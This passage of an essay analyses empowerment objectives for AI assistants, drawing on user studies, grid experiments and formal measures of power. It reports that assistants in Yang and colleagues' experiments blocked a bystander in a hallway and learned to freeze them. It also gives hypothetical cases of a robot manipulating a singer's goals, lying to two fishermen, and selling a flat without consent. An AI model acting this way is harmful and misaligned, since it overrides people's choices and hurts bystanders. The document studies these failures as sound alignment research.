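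### The coding assistant

The best evidence from real people comes from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis and colleagues. Its coding assistant writes only the predictable parts of a program.

Predictability limits effective empowerment because a person's next word can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the word itself. A person therefore gains little control by writing predictable text. But this uncertainty is only an upper limit, so unpredictable text may also give little control. For example, the name a programmer gives a variable may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

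The method also implicitly models goals. A language model estimates which text is predictable from the code so far, without access to the problem the programmer is solving. Its estimate amounts to a guess about what people usually want at that point.

Ellis and colleagues trained it on another language model's attempts at 4,138 programming questions. The model that wrote these attempts also simulated the programmer in their main tests, on 554 problems. The method also raised success rates when a different model simulated the programmer.

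In the user study, the 18 participants worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the extra training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

| | Empowering assistant | Rival assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
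| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Most participants preferred the empowering assistant, but only 11 of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The averages also imply that each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions and about 21 of the other assistant's. People seem to have liked it because it got in the way less, which is a real but modest benefit. The other assistant didn't try to work out what the programmer wanted, so the study can't show whether an assistant that did would be better or worse than the empowering one.

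Human preferences also influenced the choice of threshold. In the simulated tests, the assistant learned from stretches of code with a total probability above about 0.8. For the user study, the researchers lowered the threshold to 1/16 because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. At that level, a training example can include a choice that only one programmer in ten would make.

Some of the same researchers later studied agents that increase their own empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimated an agent's empowerment from how many distinct skills it could carry out from a given state, and trained it to seek states where it could carry out many. In *Crafter*, a survival game, agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night when enemies appeared. But even though these agents had nobody to help, the researchers still had to judge which outcomes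 mattered. They measured control over the agent's inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst, because full control over health would include being able to lower it.

### Power as a limit

A more modest proposal is for the assistant to act on its beliefs about people's goals and consider human power only to rule out some actions. In one version, Heitzig and Potham's robot helps the person it works for as it would in an assistance game, but it may take an action only if it expects long-term human power afterwards to be at least as good as if power stayed at today's level forever.

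This rule protects against overconfidence. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that someone wants to move to Lisbon and could get them there by selling their flat without asking. If the sale would cut their power from 3 bits to 2, the rule forbids it, no matter how sure the assistant is.

The rule would also forbid helping the couple to have a child, which cuts their power from 3.5 bits to 2. A fixed floor of 1.5 bits would allow both the birth and the sale. No floor can separate the two cases when both leave 2 bits. They differ because the couple chose to have the child, while nobody chose to sell the flat. The rule would work better if it covered only what the assistant does on its own initiative. Heitzig and Potham warn that some versions may also be impossible to follow. If an illness is reducing someone's options whatever the assistant does, no action can keep their power from falling.

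Soft maximisation, in which the robot is more likely to take actions that appear more empowering, is another way to deal with mistakes. Suppose that, because of an error, one of 1,000 possible actions appears to be worth five bits more than each of the others. A full maximiser always takes it. A soft maximiser with a degree of maximisation of 1 gives it 32 times the weight of any other action, and so takes it about 3% of the time. But if the action really is worth five bits more, the soft maximiser still fails to take it about 97% of the time.

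Softness also doesn't rule out disasters. If a robot repeatedly chooses between a harmless action and one that reduces the person's power by five bits, it takes the harmful one on average once in 33 choices. Over 100 choices, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once. A floor would forbid the harmful action every time, so the two precautions work better together, as long as the robot's measure includes the loss.

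OpenAI's guidance for its own models also treats people's power as one consideration among several. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced that the company had reorganised this guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to empowering them. But the guidance also covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone intends, so a model that follows it can't be goal-agnostic. This is evidence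 of what one developer wants from its models, not of how well the combination works.

### Is a rough model of goals safer than none?

All of these repairs rely on assumptions about what people want or which outcomes count, so they can reintroduce the errors that goal-agnosticism was supposed to avoid. Belief-weighted power needs a list of goals and a model of how each would show in behaviour. Effective empowerment treats habits as a guide to goals, and the coding assistant relies on a language model's estimate of what people usually want. A floor needs a measure of power, which requires a judgement about which outcomes count.

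A crude model of people's goals can be worse than an incomplete one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. An assistant that treats a user's immediate approval as their goal could do this even if it measured approval perfectly.

Learning people's goals can also give a robot a reason to change them. Suppose a singer who wants an opera career has a 10% chance of one and a 90% chance of a place in the village choir. A robot that scores the future by what it will then believe she wants could raise its score from 0.1 to 0.9 (with ζ = 1) by persuading her to want the choir instead, while one that gives both goals fixed, equal weights would gain nothing by doing so. Designers could make the first robot use the beliefs it held before it spoke to her, but then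 it would also ignore a genuine change of mind.

These are good reasons for caution, but ignoring evidence doesn't avoid assumptions about people's goals. Weighting all goals equally is itself a rough model of what people want, and for most people a poor one. A model based on evidence is rough too, but it can be improved.

How good does the better test have to be? Suppose again that 10% of people want pottery and the rest each want one of nine other subjects. An assistant has a test that flags 80% of the people who want pottery but also flags some who don't, and it buys pass B for everyone flagged.

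| Assistant | Potters served | Others served | Everyone served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys pass A | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Uses a test that wrongly flags 5% of others | 80% | 95% | 93.5% |
| Uses a test that wrongly flags 10% of others | 80% | 90% | 89% |

Acting on the test that wrongly flags 10% serves fewer people than ignoring it, because a flag provides evidence of only 8 to 1 and switching from pass A requires 9 to 1. An assistant that knew how weak the test was would keep buying pass A, so the danger lies less in having a rough model than in trusting it too much. Still, acting on this weaker test gives everyone at least an 80% chance of the right pass, whatever they want, while always buying A gives potters no chance.

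The answer also depends on whether the person can undo the assistant's mistake. In Du and colleagues' grid, a wrong guess did so much harm because it left the person stuck. If someone can exchange a pass the following week, the assistant can reasonably act on its best guess and learn from any complaint. But it should not sell the family farm without asking first.

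## Does the argument hold for many people at once?

So far, each assistant has served one person. Defenders of empowerment, though, often have in mind an AI that serves many people, such as Cannell's AI that empowers humanity. Their argument then requires that more power serve many people's goals at once. But a family farm usually matters to several people, and selling it can give one of them more options while taking options from the others.

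In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues call the choice of whom to empower a key consideration and warn designers to make it carefully, because power has been unequally distributed in the past. They also point out that changing one sign in their method would produce an assistant that reduces someone's power, and that people could use such an assistant against political opponents.

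### Friends ordering a pizza

One person can have more power without others having less. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would go along with it. Each friend could therefore be certain of getting any pizza they asked for, so by Tarsney's definition each has absolute power over the order.

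This works only as long as the others defer. If one friend insists on anchovies and another refuses to eat them, at least one of them won't get their way. Tarsney thinks it plausible that when people want different things and won't defer, power is at least partly rivalrous, meaning that more for one person leaves less for another. I can get the outcome I want only if you can't prevent it. He leaves open exactly when power is rivalrous.

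### Two people and one television

Suppose Ann and Ben share a television and each wants to watch one of two films. If they want the same film, they watch it. If they disagree, Ann gets her way with probability x, which an assistant can set by deciding who holds the remote control. Let q be the probability that they want the same film. Their chances of seeing the film they want are then

- Ann: q + (1 − q)x
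- Ben: q + (1 − q)(1 − x)

These always add up to 1 + q, whatever the assistant does. The table shows the case where they agree half the time.

| Who decides when they disagree | Ann gets her film | Ben gets his film |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 50% |
| A coin toss | 75% | 75% |
| Ben | 50% | 100% |

The assistant can give Ann or Ben full power over the television, but it can't give full power to both unless they always agree. Holding the remote would help either of them, whichever film they wanted. But when they disagree, any shift in control that helps one hurts the other. So the claim that power helps with whatever one wants holds for each of them individually but not for both together.

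The same thing happens in any contest. Suppose ten equally good applicants want one job, and an assistant coaches one of them so well that she becomes three times as likely to get it as any of the others. Her chance rises from 10% to 25%, and the others' chances fall to about 8% each. If all ten have such an assistant, each applicant's chance is 10% again.

Much of what an assistant can do for people isn't like this. A second television would let Ann and Ben both watch what they want, and one person's good health rarely harms anyone else's. Even when people must share a single outcome, some ways of choosing it do better overall than others. If three flatmates choose between two films, and each is equally likely to want either, a majority vote gives each of them a 75% chance of getting their film. Letting one of them decide gives that person a 100% chance and the other two 50%, a lower total.

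### Power that comes from other people's mistakes

midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, to several players. (The names are the online handles of Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner.) Each player's POWER is the best result they could get, on average over their possible goals, if everyone else kept playing as they do now.

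They then looked at constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. In chess, for example, c = 1 if a win scores 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. They proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least c:

1. Each player's best possible result is at least as good as the result they actually get.
2. The results they actually get add up to c.
3. So the best possible results add up to c or more. They add up to exactly c only if nobody could do better by changing their own play, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

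Two beginners at chess each have a POWER of nearly 1, because either could beat the other by playing perfectly. Their total is nearly 2, although only one of them can win. As they improve, each makes fewer mistakes for the other to exploit, and the total falls towards 1.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo found it troubling that total POWER increases as everyone plays worse. TurnTrout replied that people's first intuitions about power are wrong here. That may be a fair defence of the theorem, but the result is a problem for anyone who wants an assistant to maximise total POWER, because the assistant would have a reason not to give the two beginners chess lessons.

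Chess players' interests are completely opposed, unlike most people's. midco and TurnTrout suspect that there is no such scarcity when all the players want the same thing, as the friends with the pizza do. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, hypothesizes that power becomes scarcer as players' goals become less aligned. The television example fits this pattern, since Ann and Ben's total increases from 1 to 2 as q increases, but nobody in this exchange proved the hypothesis for games in general.

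### The assistant that blocked the hallway

People can also lose power when their goals don't conflict. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested assistants in small grids containing two simulated people. The assistant tried to empower one of them, the user, and gave no weight to the other, the bystander. Both people wanted to reach a star, and in some grids they had to touch a key first. They could stand on the star at the same time, and neither's reward depended on the other's.

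The researchers first trained the two people to pursue their goals alongside an assistant that acted at random. They then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant, which couldn't see anyone's goal. They tried four objectives for it: an estimate of the user's empowerment, Du and colleagues' rougher measure, and two of Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures of choice. They also varied what the assistant could do.

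| What the assistant could do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It blocked a hallway with a box, shutting the bystander in |
| Only push boxes next to it | It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box from outside the grid | The bystander lost power |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander more and more often |

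All four objectives led to the same kind of harm. In the first grid, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box where it was. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because its objective didn't reward doing so. Freezing the bystander is more worrying, since nobody had rewarded the assistant for harming them. It probably learned to do this because a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way.

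Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the star. In 106 of them, the bystander lost power while the user gained it. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block the way with the box.

The 96% figure doesn't show how often empowering one person harms others in general, because all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. The researchers designed the layout by hand to include a narrow hallway and a user trapped in a corner, and they acknowledge that the harm needs a bottleneck of this kind. But homes and hospitals have many bottlenecks, including doorways, lifts and the attention of a single nurse. An assistant that knew the user's goal and cared about nothing else could also block a hallway, so the experiments are stronger evidence against ignoring other people than against ignoring goals.

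The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues didn't expect this to solve the problem fully, but it worked better than they predicted. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander's power rose in about half and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also got more reward, but the user got significantly less than with an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment. In the original layout, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

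The researchers doubt that this remedy would work well with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do. Limiting what the assistant can do isn't a good substitute, since the assistant that could only push boxes was less useful and still did harm.

### Combining many people's power in one number

An assistant that maximises the plain sum of people's power may still shut someone in. Suppose blocking a hallway raises the user's power from 1 bit to 3 and lowers the bystander's from 2 bits to 0.5. The sum rises from 3 bits to 3.5, so the assistant would block the hallway if it had no better option.

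Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that protects those who have least. If I is a person's individual power in bits, the power of everyone together is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the measure opposes inequality. One can think of each term in the sum as a penalty for that person's lack of power. With ξ = 1, someone with no bits adds a penalty of 1, someone with one bit adds 1/2, and someone with two bits adds 1/4. P is higher when the total penalty is lower.

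In the hallway, blocking the way raises the total penalty from 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 to 1/8 + 0.71 = 0.83, so a robot using this measure would leave it open. If one person has 3 bits and another has 1, moving one bit from the first to the second reduces the total penalty from 0.625 to 0.5, and P rises from 0.68 to 1. A person's penalty shrinks towards zero as their power grows, so an all-powerful person would add nothing to the total, and giving more power to a very powerful person barely reduces it.

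The measure doesn't always favour equal shares of *resources*. Suppose two stranded people need £10 each to get home, and the robot has only £10. If £5 gives either person no power and £10 gives three bits, splitting the money equally leaves a total penalty of 2, while paying one person's full fare leaves 1.125, so the robot would buy one ticket. Heitzig and Potham find that the measure generally favours an equal split unless extra resources raise power at a steeply increasing rate, as they do here.

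Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other when true ones would leave them less able to attain their goals. For example, two fishermen might each be willing to spare the fish only if he trusted the other to do the same. The robot could then raise both men's power by falsely telling each that the other had promised to. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for differences between people's beliefs about each other and its own model's predictions.

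### How well is a person's last choice protected?

One bit of power is a free choice between two goals, and zero bits is no choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, raising k people above one bit each, however much power they gain, can't make up for reducing another person from one bit to zero.

Before the change, k + 1 people have one bit each, so the total penalty is (k + 1) / 2^ξ, which is at most 1 if k is within the limit. After the change, the person with no choice adds a penalty of 1 and the others add a positive amount, so the total is higher.

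| ξ | Number of people whose gains can never outweigh one person's last bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |

Beyond that number, the protection can fail. With ξ = 2, four people who each go from one bit to more than two would outweigh one person's loss of all choice. To protect a single person against the combined gains of everyone else alive, ξ would have to be about 33. But then, if one person had one bit and everybody else had three, giving that person another tenth of a bit would outweigh any gain for all the others.

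Heitzig and Potham grant that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, roughly the idea that everyone should keep some small area of choice that others can't take away for their own benefit.

That is a reasonable view about fairness, but it doesn't follow from counting goals. Suppose Ann and Ben could have one bit each, or Ann could have five bits and Ben none. Adding up their bits ranks the second arrangement higher, while Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1 ranks the first higher. Both rules use the same facts about how many goals each person can attain and how reliably, but they weigh Ann's gain against Ben's loss differently.

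Any AI that serves several people has to decide how to weigh them against each other, even if it knows exactly what each of them wants. This limits how far empowerment can avoid value judgements. Another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms adds a further value judgement: it must make no difference *which* person has a given amount of power. A nurse's robot therefore could not favour the nurse over a patient or a visitor. When Yang and colleagues' assistant counted both people equally, its user got less reward, and whether that is a fault depends on whom one thinks the assistant is for.
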